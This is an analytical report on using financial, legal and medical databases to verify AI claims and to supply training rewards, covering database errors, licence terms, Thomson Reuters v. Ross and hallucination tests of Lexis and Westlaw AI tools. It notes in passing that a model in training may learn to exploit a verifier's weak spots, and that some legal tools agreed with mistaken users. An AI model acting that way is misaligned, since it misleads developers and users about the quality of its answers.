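Financial databases can be compared directly with company filings, because US companies tag the figures in their filings in a machine-readable format called XBRL. In *Using XBRL to Conduct a Large-Scale Study of Discrepancies between the Accounting Numbers in Compustat and SEC 10-K Filings*, Chychyla and Kogan (2015) used these tags to check 30 line items in Compustat, S&P Global's database of company accounts. They covered about 5,000 companies and annual reports from October 2011 to September 2012. For 17 of the 30 items, Compustat's values differed significantly from those in the filings.

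The test checks whether an item differs across companies as a group, and many of the differences are deliberate, so the result doesn't mean that more than half of Compustat's figures are wrong. Suppose a company reports $400 million in selling, general and administrative expenses and, on a separate line, $150 million in research and development. Compustat's standard definition includes research and development in the first item, so the database shows $550 million. A verifier that checks the true claim "the company reported $400 million in selling, general and administrative expenses" against the standardised field will reject it.

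The wording of the claim usually shows which figure to use. If the claim states what a company reported, the verifier needs the filing or a feed's as-reported field. If it ranks ten companies by operating margin, the standardised figures are better, because the filings may define the margin differently.

Restatements raise a similar problem with dates. Suppose a company reports 2023 revenue of $1.2 billion, sells a division the next year, and restates its 2023 revenue as $1.0 billion in its 2024 report. An analyst who wrote in mid-2024 that the company was worth three times its 2023 revenue was using the original figure, which implies a value of $3.6 billion. Against the restated figure the multiple is 3.6, and the claim looks false. To check the claim, the verifier needs the data as they stood on the day the analyst wrote.

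The original figure isn't always the right one, either. If the remaining business made $1.1 billion in 2024, it grew by 10%, but comparing that with the original $1.2 billion would show an 8% decline caused only by the sale.

A date stamp on each record solves this only if the vendor leaves old records alone. In *Rewriting History*, Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston (2009) compared seven downloads, made between 2000 and 2007, of the I/B/E/S database of analysts' stock recommendations (now owned by LSEG). The downloads should have agreed on past recommendations, but between 1.6% and 21.7% of the matched records differed from one to the next. Some recommendations had changed, some records had appeared or disappeared, and others had lost the analyst's name.

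The changes clustered by the analyst's reputation, the size and status of the brokerage, and how bold the recommendation was, and they altered the measured profits of trading strategies based on the data. The study is old and covers one product, so it doesn't show how often vendors alter records today. Still, a verifier that queries only the current database can't detect such a change. A developer would have to keep dated copies, if the licence allows it, and compare them.

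### Questions that no source settles

Hellyer classed some citations as ambiguous because reasonable experts could disagree about what the later court had done. Demir and Canbaz excluded these, reducing the 357 citations to 329, so about 8% had no single right answer even for a librarian reading the opinion. The citators didn't mark any of them as ambiguous. Hellyer objected to this in particular, and Filevine quotes him as saying that the services present their labels as fact, so the answer a lawyer gets depends mainly on which service they use.

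Federal appeals courts may also read the same statute in opposite ways until the Supreme Court takes up the question. During such a split, it is true that "courts are divided" and false that the statute has one meaning everywhere, even though a verifier can find a sound decision supporting the false claim. A claim about the law in one circuit may still have a definite answer.

Citators do have labels for such conflicts, and 16 of the 239 citations that Demir and Canbaz tested carried one. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 12 of the 16, but only about a third of its conflict labels were correct. A verifier with that error rate would often treat settled law as unsettled, and so reject true claims or abstain when it had the answer.

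Two good medical trials can reach different results. In 2018 the ADRENAL trial found that the steroid hydrocortisone did not significantly reduce deaths among patients with septic shock, and the APROCCHSS trial, published the same month, found fewer deaths with hydrocortisone plus a second steroid. The extra drug or the sicker patients in APROCCHSS may explain the difference. A verifier that retrieves only one of the trials will confidently approve or reject the claim that steroids save lives in septic shock. The editors of a point-of-care reference such as UpToDate should have read both, but their recommendation is still a judgement, so a verifier should approve "UpToDate recommends this" more readily than "this is proven to work".

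The disagreement over atorvastatin and dabigatran might be of this sort, or one of the databases might have a bad entry. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell which, so the verifier would have to check the studies each entry cites. If both entries cite the same studies, the editors probably differ in judgement.

### What curation adds, and when a second database helps

Vendors argue that their editors make the databases worth paying for. LexisNexis (2024) presents Shepard's, which goes back to the 1870s, as the most comprehensive editorial analysis of the law, and warns lawyers against assuming that rival services work the same way. Its 2026 study reports that Shepard's gives 98.7% of cases a signal, including signals for positive treatment, while KeyCite leaves 77% without a flag. Positive signals have some value for a verifier because they point to later treatment it can read, whereas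 a blank only means that nobody recorded anything negative.

Some independent results support the vendors. In Mart's searches, 67% of Westlaw's top results and 57% of Lexis's were relevant, compared with about 40% for the newer services. Editorial indexing may explain the difference, but so may the search software. The near-complete coverage of dangerous drug interactions is stronger evidence. The failure rates Hellyer found count against the vendors, because the citators did worst at interpretation, which is the editors' job.

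Several of these audits advise professionals to consult more than one product. How much a second product helps depends on how often both fail on the same items. Shepard's failed on 33% of Hellyer's citations and KeyCite on 38%. If the failures were independent, both would fail on about 12.5% of the citations, and KeyCite would expose most of Shepard's errors. If KeyCite failed on every citation that Shepard's did, it would expose none of those errors.

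The available evidence suggests that Shepard's (Lexis) and KeyCite (Westlaw) each miss relevant results that the other finds. Mart compared them on 90 cases in 2013, and Filevine reports that their results overlapped by only 33%. It found that 42% of Shepard's results were relevant and missing from KeyCite, while 31% of KeyCite's were relevant and missing from Shepard's. Filevine's product manager also tested both services on a single case, *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel*. Legal Tech Monitor reports that Westlaw listed 28 negative treatments in published opinions and Lexis listed 13, with an overlap of about 41%.

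He took this to mean that a lawyer with either service might miss opinions that the other has. But Lexis was probably missing far more than Westlaw. If the overlap is the number of opinions on both services divided by the number of distinct opinions on either, then about 12 of the 13 on Lexis were also on Westlaw. Lexis would have added one opinion to Westlaw's list, and Westlaw would have added 16 to Lexis's. This is one case, chosen by a competitor, and it may not be typical, but it shows that low overlap alone doesn't make both subscriptions worth having.

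A second source also adds false alarms if the verifier rejects a claim whenever either source contradicts it. With the three drug databases that Fung and colleagues tested, issuing an alert for every warning in any of them would produce at least 145 alerts per 1,000 prescriptions and possibly as many as 254. It is better for the verifier to open the original document when the sources disagree. This takes more time, but only for those claims.

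Two sources that agree may have drawn on the same information, so a verifier should check where each got it. UpToDate takes its drug entries from Lexicomp, which is also owned by Wolters Kluwer, so checking a dose in both is close to checking it once. If a company makes a mistake in a filing, two financial feeds will both repeat it. Citators that rely on citations also miss the same conflicts. If a 2005 decision contradicts one from 1985 without citing it, neither Shepard's nor KeyCite would have a citation to flag. Filevine says its own citator finds such conflicts by searching for similar reasoning. A verifier could run that kind of search too, but it would then have to decide without an editor's label whether the two decisions conflict.

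## What licences allow a verifier to do

A verifier would be more reliable if it could open original documents, keep dated copies and query a second database, but the customer's contract may prohibit any of these. A typical contract has separate rules for how customers obtain the material, how long they keep it and what they do with it, so a verifier might be allowed to read an entry but not to save it.

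Copyright is a separate limit that applies even to people who never agreed to a licence. It doesn't protect the text of court opinions, but a licence can still restrict how a subscriber downloads them, so a use that is lawful under copyright may breach the licence.

### The published terms

Thomson Reuters' *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* prohibits customers from using the company's property, or that of its outside content providers, "to train or develop" any artificial intelligence or machine learning software. The word "develop" is broad, and arguably covers checking a verifier's answers against Westlaw to choose between two prompts, even though this doesn't train a model.

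Thomson Reuters' US *General Terms and Conditions* license the company to copy, store and process a customer's data as needed to provide its services, and allow its AI features to take that data as input. A laboratory that used these services to check an unreleased model's output would be sending that output to a company that sells its own AI products.

LexisNexis' *General Terms and Conditions* (2026), which took effect in the United States on 5 June 2026, incorporates "required flow-through terms" from a supplementary document. Such terms usually pass on conditions set by outside suppliers, so two sources in the same subscription may have different rules.

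The July 2025 version of LexisNexis' Australian contract, *Global Platform General Terms and Conditions* (2025), prohibits access by "mechanical, programmatic, robotic, scripted" or other automated means. With some exceptions, customers may not store material in a database or keep it for more than ninety days. They may use it with language models only as the contract's AI clause allows. The November reissue has the same limits on storage and AI use. US customers' contracts may differ from the Australian one.

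LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a sister company that sells identity and fraud data to banks and insurers, has stricter terms. Its *Data Terms* excludes automated use and use with AI unless the customer's order form expressly grants them. Its *Core Terms* (January 2025) prohibits customers from training a language model on the data or letting one access it. The corresponding clause in LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2023) covered only training. Under the newer wording, a verifier built on a language model can't read the data without special permission, even if nobody trains on its verdicts.

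Each customer has to look for the same clauses in its own agreement. A hospital can't tell from these examples what its UpToDate contract permits, and a bank can't tell what it may do with FactSet or LSEG data.

### From a reader to a training reward

Publishers designed these subscriptions for people who read the database themselves, and this use raises the fewest questions. A lawyer can look up a case on Westlaw, see that a later court overruled it, and remove it from a brief.

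The same lawyer might instead ask an AI agent such as Claude whether the case is still good law, and the agent would query Westlaw under the lawyer's account. Thomson Reuters sells this kind of access through its MCP connector, so it clearly permits some form of it. That doesn't mean it permits a script that logs in to the ordinary website and copies the page, even if the lawyer sees the same answer.

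A verifier that runs at scale makes similar requests thousands of times a day, and nobody reads most of the results. Permission for an agent to help a subscriber doesn't obviously cover this. The developer may also be checking answers that it sells to people without a subscription. The Australian Lexis terms prohibit offering any part of the material to third parties for commercial resale or redistribution. A verdict that quotes a headnote might break that rule, but one that says only "supported" probably wouldn't.

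A verifier whose verdicts train another model is the hardest use to fit within these terms. The table shows what the published terms allow, though a large customer may be able to negotiate different ones.

| Use | Thomson Reuters, legal AI terms | LexisNexis, Australian terms of 2025 | LexisNexis Risk Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| An agent answers a subscriber | Permitted through the company's connector | Only as the AI clause allows | Only if the order form grants it |
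| A verifier checks outputs at scale | Unclear | Automated access prohibited in the July version | Only if the order form grants it |
| Verdicts train a model | Probably prohibited | Automated access prohibited; status of rewards unclear | Prohibited without permission for model access; status of rewards unclear |

### Is a reward a form of training on the text?

Suppose a verifier reads a Westlaw headnote, marks a claim as true and returns a reward of 1. The model in training never receives the headnote, so it isn't obvious that the developer has used the headnote "to train" the model.

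A developer could argue that training on a text means adjusting a model to predict or imitate it, whereas a reward only indicates whether the model's own answer was good. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, so a million verdicts carry at most 125 kilobytes, or roughly 20,000 words of plain English. The real amount would be much smaller, because most verdicts are partly predictable. The model might learn which drug combinations a database lists as dangerous, but it would be unlikely to learn the editors' sentences.

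The publisher could reply that its contract restricts use of the database, not just copying its text. The developer consulted the database to decide which answers to reinforce, and the model would have turned out differently without it. On that reading, the database was a training tool even though none of its text reached the model.

The 2023 terms of LexisNexis Risk Solutions cover training a model "using a Product" or "based on any output" of one, if somebody could then use or sell the trained model. Training on a verifier's reward fits that description well. The 2025 clause refers to training a model "from" licensed content, so a developer could more easily argue that it doesn't cover training on a reward, but the same clause also prohibits the verifier from reading the content.

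For Westlaw, the publisher's reading seems stronger to me than the developer's, because of the word "develop". A careful developer would ask for written permission that explicitly mentions rewards, and would limit the verifier's feedback to verdicts without explanations. If the verifier quotes a headnote to explain its decision and the model trains on that explanation, the licensed text has become training data under either reading.

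### Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

The closest court case concerns a legal search engine. As Judge Stephanos Bibas explains in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2025), Ross wanted legal questions and answers to train its product, so it asked to license Westlaw's content. Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then bought about 25,000 memos from LegalEase, whose lawyers had used Westlaw headnotes to write the memos' questions. According to National Law Review's *Headnote to Self*, each memo paired a question with four to six court opinions.

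Ross's product returned passages from opinions and never showed users a headnote. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. In 2023, Judge Bibas mostly refused to decide the case without a jury. He changed his mind shortly before the trial and ruled again on 11 February 2025.

The judge compared 2,830 headnotes, one by one, with the memo questions and the original opinions. For 2,243 of them, he found the copying so obvious that no reasonable jury could disagree. He held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, even those that quote an opinion word for word, because an editor had to choose which words mattered. He compared this choice to a sculptor's decision about what to cut from a block of marble.

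Ross's main defence was fair use, which in US law permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Bibas found for Ross on the nature of the work and the amount taken. He gave more weight to the other two factors and found against Ross on both, because Ross had copied the headnotes to build a substitute for Westlaw and had harmed a potential market for AI training data.

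The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit affirmed the ruling on 29 September 2026. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* describes it as the first federal appellate decision on whether training an AI system is fair use. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* reports that the appeals court, unlike Bibas, also found that the amount copied weighed against Ross, because Ross had copied whole headnotes when the opinions were freely available.

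Ross petitioned the full court to reconsider, as Schliep (2026) reported on 4 November in *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The court declined on 2 December, according to Moreno (2026) in *3rd Circ. Won't Rehear Ross' Westlaw AI Copyright Appeal*. The case now returns to Delaware for trial on damages and the remaining issues, including whether some of the headnotes' copyrights have expired. Ross no longer operates.

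### What the ruling means for checking claims

The decision makes it risky to copy a publisher's editorial work to build a competing product, even if users never see the copies. Hiring a contractor to do the copying doesn't avoid the risk, since the courts treated LegalEase's copying as Ross's. A laboratory that paid lawyers to turn headnotes into test questions for a legal assistant would face a similar risk.

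A verifier's developer would be in a better position if the lawyers read the opinions and wrote only "true" or "false" beside each claim. Judge Bibas ruled against Ross only where a memo question closely followed the headnote's wording and not the opinion's, and a one-word verdict contains none of the headnote's wording. The lawyers' Westlaw contract might still prohibit the work, and Thomson Reuters also sued Ross for interfering with its contracts. According to National Law Review, a law firm that had invested in Ross lent it a Westlaw subscription, although the terms of service prohibited this.

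Neither court considered a program that reads a licensed source and returns a verdict. Such a program may make temporary copies, but it does so to check a claim, which is closer to what an ordinary subscriber does. This comparison is weaker if the verdicts train a legal assistant that competes with Westlaw. Bibas also counted the memos that Ross had set aside for validation, about a fifth of the total, as used "to train its AI". Nobody seems to have argued about the distinction between validation and training, so this is weak support for treating a verifier's checks as training.

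The appeals court accepted that copying can be justified when it is necessary to reach material that copyright doesn't protect, such as the code needed to make two programs compatible. But Ross could have used the opinions themselves. Bibas also wrote that Ross could have created, or paid others to create, everything that Thomson Reuters had made. A court could say the same of a citator, even if a developer argued that its verifier needs a commercial one because no free service matches it.

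Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* describes a contrasting April 2026 decision by the same court about UpCodes, a searchable database of building codes. UpCodes had republished private technical standards that lawmakers had incorporated into the codes, and the court thought this was probably fair use because it told people what the law is. The decision may help a verifier that checks claims about those standards. It helps much less with headnotes, which explain the law but aren't part of it. The result also depended on the standards body's failure to prove that it had lost business.

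The appeals court left open whether training a model that writes new text is fair use. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) summarises two 2025 trial-court decisions that favoured AI companies. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge found fair use on the evidence before him but warned that large volumes of AI output could harm the market for the originals.

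A developer who trains a general assistant with a verifier's rewards could rely on these cases but would have to explain whether text it retrieved in breach of a subscription counts as lawfully acquired. The developer would also face the appeals court's concern about lost licensing income, which becomes more relevant as publishers sell access to AI systems.

### Connectors and missing modules

Publishers now sell some of this access. On 26 June, FactSet (2026) announced a limited release of a connector for portfolio analytics, adding to the data tools it already offers inside Claude. The connector returns figures that an investment firm has already calculated and approved, such as a fund's performance and risk. A verifier could use it to check a claim that a fund beat its benchmark by two percentage points last quarter, which public data might not settle.

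FactSet also promotes the connector to engineers who build their own agents. Such an agent would suit a firm that wants to check its analysts' reports before clients see them. But this promotion is not permission to train a model on the results.

A subscription often covers only some of a vendor's data. In *Bypassing Document Ingestion*, Mansouri, Pilla and colleagues (2026) built their own connector to LSEG for an experiment on financial questions, using services included in a licence for its Workspace product. They note that the standard licence leaves out the Filings API, which supplies the text of company reports. A verifier with that licence could look up a company's revenue but might not find the paragraph that explains why it fell. For US companies, it could get that paragraph free from the regulator.

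LSEG announced its own MCP server in October 2025. Mansouri and colleagues report that in March 2026 its tools still centred on currencies and fixed income, so they wrote tools for company accounts. Coverage may have widened since. In a 2026 post, *The hidden economics of AI agents*, Prince, LSEG's head of enterprise AI, lists company fundamentals, analysts' estimates and news among the content available, though customers can access only what they have paid for.

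If the customer hasn't bought a module, such as the filings service, the connector may return nothing, which can be mistaken for missing evidence. The developer should have the connector return different codes for "no permission" and "no record", and test it on claims whose answers are already known.

The tools can also change. Anthropic warns users that it can't verify that connectors will work as intended or that they won't change. This is a small risk for someone asking a single question, but in a training run that lasts weeks, a change to one tool could alter the reward for the same answer partway through.

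### What a training run might cost

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 prompts and the model writes eight responses to each, or 160,000 in all. If each response contains 20 claims, the verifier must check 3.2 million claims. The number of database queries depends on the verifier's design. The table uses the search rates that Zheng and colleagues measured for three verifiers with web search. The prices are invented because vendors commonly negotiate bulk access privately.

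| Verifier | Searches per response | Total queries | Cost at 1 cent each | Cost at 10 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 107 | 17.1 million | $171,000 | $1.7 million |
| VeriScore | 19 | 3.0 million | $30,000 | $304,000 |
| Zheng and colleagues' system | 3 | 480,000 | $4,800 | $48,000 |

The verifier's design affects cost more than a tenfold difference in price does. A developer could save more by sending only specialist claims to the paid database and using the web for the rest. Storing results would also reduce the cost, because eight responses to the same prompt will repeat many claims. But stored results form a database, and the Australian Lexis terms generally prohibit storing material in one, so a developer under such terms could have to pay for the same page eight times.

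These volumes also don't fit a subscription priced for one person. A lawyer who runs 50 searches a day, 250 days a year, runs 12,500 a year. One training run with the VeriScore design would make as many searches as that lawyer would in 243 years.

Besides the query fee, a developer pays for the verifier's language model to read the results. Prince says the model also processes the descriptions of the available tools, and that a badly chosen tool leads to another call. If each query in the VeriScore case returned 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and reading a million tokens cost $1, reading the results would add about $6,000. Reading descriptions of all 23 FactSet tools before every query, at 200 tokens each, would add another $14,000. A developer can avoid most of that $14,000 by giving the verifier only the tools it needs. Prince says LSEG's connector reduces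 such waste through clearer descriptions and shorter responses, but gives no measurements.

Time may be a tighter limit than money when a connector returns the vendor's own AI research. If each check took five minutes and the vendor allowed 100 requests at once, 3.2 million checks would take about 111 days. Retrieving raw search results would probably be much faster. For training, a developer would do better to use a cheaper verifier and audit it by running the vendor's AI research on a small sample.

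### Outside tests under the same limits

Rules against automated access apply equally to independent researchers and developers. Magesh and colleagues tested legal research products with just over 200 questions and reviewed the answers by hand. They say these products have "far more restrictive conditions of use" than AI systems in other fields. Some vendors are missing from a later legal benchmark. Researchers have also had to query clinical tools by hand.

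A small test can show that a product makes many mistakes, but it can't measure a low error rate precisely. With 200 questions, an observed error rate of 17% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. With 10,000 questions, the margin would be under one point. Precision matters more for verifiers, because false approval rates of 2% and 4% would have very different effects in training. On 100 false claims, those rates would produce about two and four errors, too few to tell the verifiers apart.

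Storage limits make the results harder to check. If a researcher has to delete the retrieved passages after ninety days, a reviewer who questions a verdict six months later may not be able to see the evidence behind it. Running the search again may not recover the same text, because the publisher could have changed the entry. The researcher could keep the verdict, the date and the document's identifier, but those wouldn't show whether the verifier misread the passage or the passage was wrong.

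Some software contracts also prohibit customers from publishing performance tests, even when they allow customers to run them. Lawyers call this a DeWitt clause, after a computer scientist whose published tests annoyed the database company Oracle. Anyone planning to test a verifier should look for such a clause before signing.

Publishers restrict how customers use their databases because editors are expensive, and a customer who could copy the whole database would have little reason to keep paying. Publishers also license some of their content from others and can't grant rights they don't have. Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence because the two companies competed. Ross argued on appeal that its use of the headnotes had advanced science and widened access to justice, according to Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025). Bibas had already answered the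 access argument by noting that court opinions are free to read.

None of these reasons is a strong objection to a supervised test that keeps the content on the publisher's system. A publisher could let an outside group run 10,000 claims through a connector, retain the passages for later review and publish the error rates without releasing the text. The publisher would have to agree in advance not to block publication of the results. Otherwise, the published tests would tend to be the favourable ones.

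## Tests of legal research tools built on full databases

Despite the contractual limits, a few groups have published tests of legal AI products. These tests matter for verifiers because a tool that searches all of Lexis or Westlaw has nearly complete coverage of published US law, so most of its mistakes must come from searching or reading. Magesh and colleagues ran the most detailed test, querying products from both companies in the spring of 2024.

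### The questions and the grading

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before the test, so that they couldn't pick questions after seeing which ones caused errors. They took 20 from LegalBench, a set of legal tasks for language models, and 20 from a bar exam course.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | A practice question from the bar exam |
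| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Must employers in the Sixth Circuit accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard? |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case holding that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case from 1994? |

The researchers pasted each question by hand into Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The first two search their owners' databases of cases, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI, sold by Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, searches only Practical Law, a collection of articles and guides by the company's lawyers. For comparison, GPT-4 answered the same questions without searching any sources.

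Three people graded the answers. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as accurate if it was correct and grounded. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, missed the point of the question or gave a correct answer without a citation. A fourth person regraded 48 answers using only the written instructions and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

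| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | 175 |

Ask Practical Law AI left far more questions without a complete answer, probably because its collection is much smaller. But it still hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI overall. Among complete answers, nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's were hallucinated, compared with about 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw's tool.

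The researchers found that all three products hallucinated less than GPT-4, partly because the Thomson Reuters products answered fewer questions. When those products did answer, they were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4. The researchers had also told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have made it less likely to decline questions it couldn't answer. Because GPT-4 couldn't search, the comparison doesn't show whether a paid database is better than the free web.

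A verifier usually judges one claim at a time, while in these figures a whole answer counts as hallucinated if any part of it is wrong. If a Westlaw answer made ten claims, each with the same independent chance of being wrong, an error rate of about 4% per claim would be enough for a third of the answers to contain an error. Length also explains some of the gap between the products. If errors occurred at a steady rate per word, a Westlaw answer as short as the average Lexis+ AI answer would contain an error about 22% of the time, which is still above the 17% for Lexis+ AI.

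The false-premise questions come closest to a verifier's job because the tool has to reject a false statement. The products were more accurate on these than on any other type of question. When the researchers asked for a case showing that negligent government action can violate the right to due process, Lexis+ AI replied that only intentional action can violate it, and cited cases to support this. Ask Practical Law AI seldom hallucinated on these questions, but it refused to answer nearly all of them.

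This is encouraging about false approvals, but there were only 22 false-premise questions, and the graders also gave credit for refusals that mentioned finding no relevant sources. A tool that rejected every premise would also have scored well. To measure false rejections, the researchers would have needed to include similar questions with true premises.

### Where the errors came from

Each product lists the documents its search retrieved, but not the passages the language model received. Magesh and colleagues compared these documents with the answers and assigned each hallucination one or more likely causes.

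| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

In one retrieval failure, Lexis+ AI was asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, but found a source on "moral turpitude", a different concept. Inapplicable authority is a source from the wrong court, place or statute, or one that a later court has overruled. For example, Lexis+ AI answered a question about a bankruptcy deadline by citing a case about deadlines in tax court. A reasoning error occurs when the model misreads a relevant document.

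These percentages are shares of each product's hallucinations, so multiplying them by the hallucination rates gives shares of all questions. Poor retrieval contributed to errors on about 8% of questions for Lexis+ AI and 7% for Westlaw's tool, while reasoning errors contributed on about 5% and 20%. Westlaw's tool therefore did worse mainly because it made more errors in reasoning about the material it retrieved, and its longer answers gave it more opportunities to make them.

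According to the researchers, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool could in principle reach every document needed to answer the questions, so missing documents did not cause the errors. Paying for complete coverage would not have eliminated them.

Improving retrieval takes legal analysis as well as better search. One bar exam question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the answer depended on the law of negligence. A verifier has an advantage because the claim it checks often names the rule or case at issue. If the claim is only that the court should dismiss the lawsuit, the verifier has to work out the legal issue before it can search.

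### How a verifier would have judged the answers

In one answer, Westlaw's tool cited a nonexistent paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure as stating that certain filing deadlines are "jurisdictional". A court must dismiss a case that misses a jurisdictional deadline, even if the other side doesn't object. The tool's legal claim is probably wrong too, because the Supreme Court held in *Kontrick v. Ryan* (2004) that deadlines under a related rule are not jurisdictional. The error seems to have come from a 1996 bankruptcy court decision that the tool retrieved.

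Westlaw has both the rules and *Kontrick*, so the database wasn't at fault. The search returned an outdated decision, and the model then attributed a statement to the rule that the rule doesn't contain. A verifier that opened the rule would have rejected the claim about the paragraph. If the model had claimed only that the deadlines are jurisdictional, a verifier that stopped at the 1996 decision would have approved the claim. A verifier that found *Kontrick* would probably have rejected it, though it would also have had to recognise that the two rules are similar enough for *Kontrick* to apply.

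The other example is the claim that courts still apply *Casey*'s "undue burden" test to abortion laws, which has been outdated since *Dobbs*. Lexis+ AI made this claim, citing *Reynolds*, in a trial run that doesn't count towards its 17%. Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake in the scored test, citing three Practical Law articles that all discuss the end of *Roe* and *Casey*. One has "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

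Ask Practical Law AI retrieved three articles from its database that contained the answer, but misread them. A verifier that read any of the three correctly would have rejected the claim. Lexis+ AI failed at retrieval because it relied on *Reynolds* even though its database also holds *Dobbs*. Shepard's showed a positive signal beside *Reynolds*, which would have misled a verifier that checked only the cited case.

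The other errors that Magesh and colleagues describe vary in how hard they would be to catch.

| Answer | Problem | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw: *Reid v. Fargo* doesn't mention the *Hesper* case | The court relied on *Hesper* | A text search of the opinion |
| Lexis: the rule in *Arturo D.* is good law, citing *People v. Lopez* | *Lopez* overruled it | A citator check on *Arturo D.*, or reading *Lopez* |
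| Westlaw: *Robers v. U.S.* treats collateral as a return of the lender's money | The court held the opposite | Reading the holding |
| Westlaw: the court in *Bragg v. Linden* recognised players' rights in digital property | The court was describing the defendant's announcement | Working out who is speaking in the passage |
| Lexis: the Eleventh Circuit hasn't settled the test for a type of retaliation claim | *Lapham v. Walgreen*, which the answer cites, controls | Ranking the cases by court and date |

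Ordinary code could do the text search. A second language model might repeat the mistake about *Bragg*, especially if it received the sentence about players' rights without the words attributing it to the company. A verifier should therefore retrieve enough of an opinion to show whether the court is ruling, reciting the facts or describing a party's argument.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers also suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out cases that KeyCite had marked with a red flag, which may have made some errors harder to detect. One answer repeated an exception from a 2003 Missouri appeals court decision that the state's supreme court had overruled in 2004, and its source appeared only in the search results below the answer.

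If the suspicion is correct, a filter meant to keep bad law out of the citations did not keep it out of the text. A verifier could have a similar problem if its developer removed flagged cases from the search results. When checking a claim based on an overruled case, it might find nothing and abstain, even though the case and its red flag would have justified rejecting the claim.

### What the vendors objected to

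Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis both disputed the findings, partly over access, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). Thomson Reuters refused three requests to test AI-Assisted Research, so the first version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI couldn't search Westlaw's case law, so it wasn't a fair test of Westlaw. Thomson Reuters gave the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research after they released those results. They tested it in late May 2024, and it hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

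Thomson Reuters also said that its internal tests showed a lower rate. That could be true, since the company may have used easier questions or a narrower definition of hallucination. But LLRX quotes a legal blog's complaint that the vendors relied on unpublished internal data. Without the questions and grading rules, outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from the test rather than the product.

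The study's questions may be harder than those lawyers usually ask. Magesh and colleagues say they chose hard questions because lawyers need research most on those and because the vendors had claimed to avoid hallucinations altogether. They say their error rates are not estimates for everyday use, and that only the vendors know what customers ask. They also found errors in every category of question, so the results don't depend on one unusual type.

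The right mix of test questions for a verifier depends on how it will be used. A law firm checking routine memos would face easier claims than these. During training, though, a model may learn to make the kinds of claims the verifier judges poorly, so a developer would learn more from testing the verifier on hard questions than on a typical week of customer questions.

The companies also define hallucination differently. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which is defensible if it means only that each link leads to a real document. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use the word only for invented authorities, while another applied it to any plausible but false response. The researchers object that, under the narrowest definition, a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer and never hallucinate. Their broader definition is more useful to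 a verifier's developer because checking that a case exists is relatively easy. But that definition also counts correct statements with bad citations, so neither the 17% nor the 33% is a rate of false legal statements.

The products have since changed. LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI soon after the test, and LLRX lists two later products, LexisNexis' Protégé from January 2025 and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel from August 2025. Thomson Reuters acquired an earlier tool of the same name when it bought the legal technology company Casetext in 2023. Westlaw's tested tool appeared to run on GPT-4, which is far behind current models, so the new products probably misread less often. The 2024 error rates are therefore a poor guide to current ones, but the causes of those errors are still worth testing for.

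### When ChatGPT nearly matches the legal tools

Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, compared three specialist legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT, which could search the open web. Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, collected 200 research questions and reference answers from law firms, and dropped one because of an error. It put the questions to each product in July 2025. Lawyers at a US firm answered the same questions and could use any research tools except generative AI.

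At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

The legal tools and ChatGPT both averaged 80% on accuracy. The legal tools averaged six points higher on sourcing, which counts for 40% of the final score. That difference adds 2.4 points to their final score, which is most of their small advantage over ChatGPT. The four-point spread among the AI products is small enough that chance could explain much of it.

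This suggests that free web sources were good enough to answer most everyday legal questions in this test. A specialist product may add little if a verifier only has to decide whether statements about everyday law are true, but it would probably help more if the verifier also has to confirm the citation.

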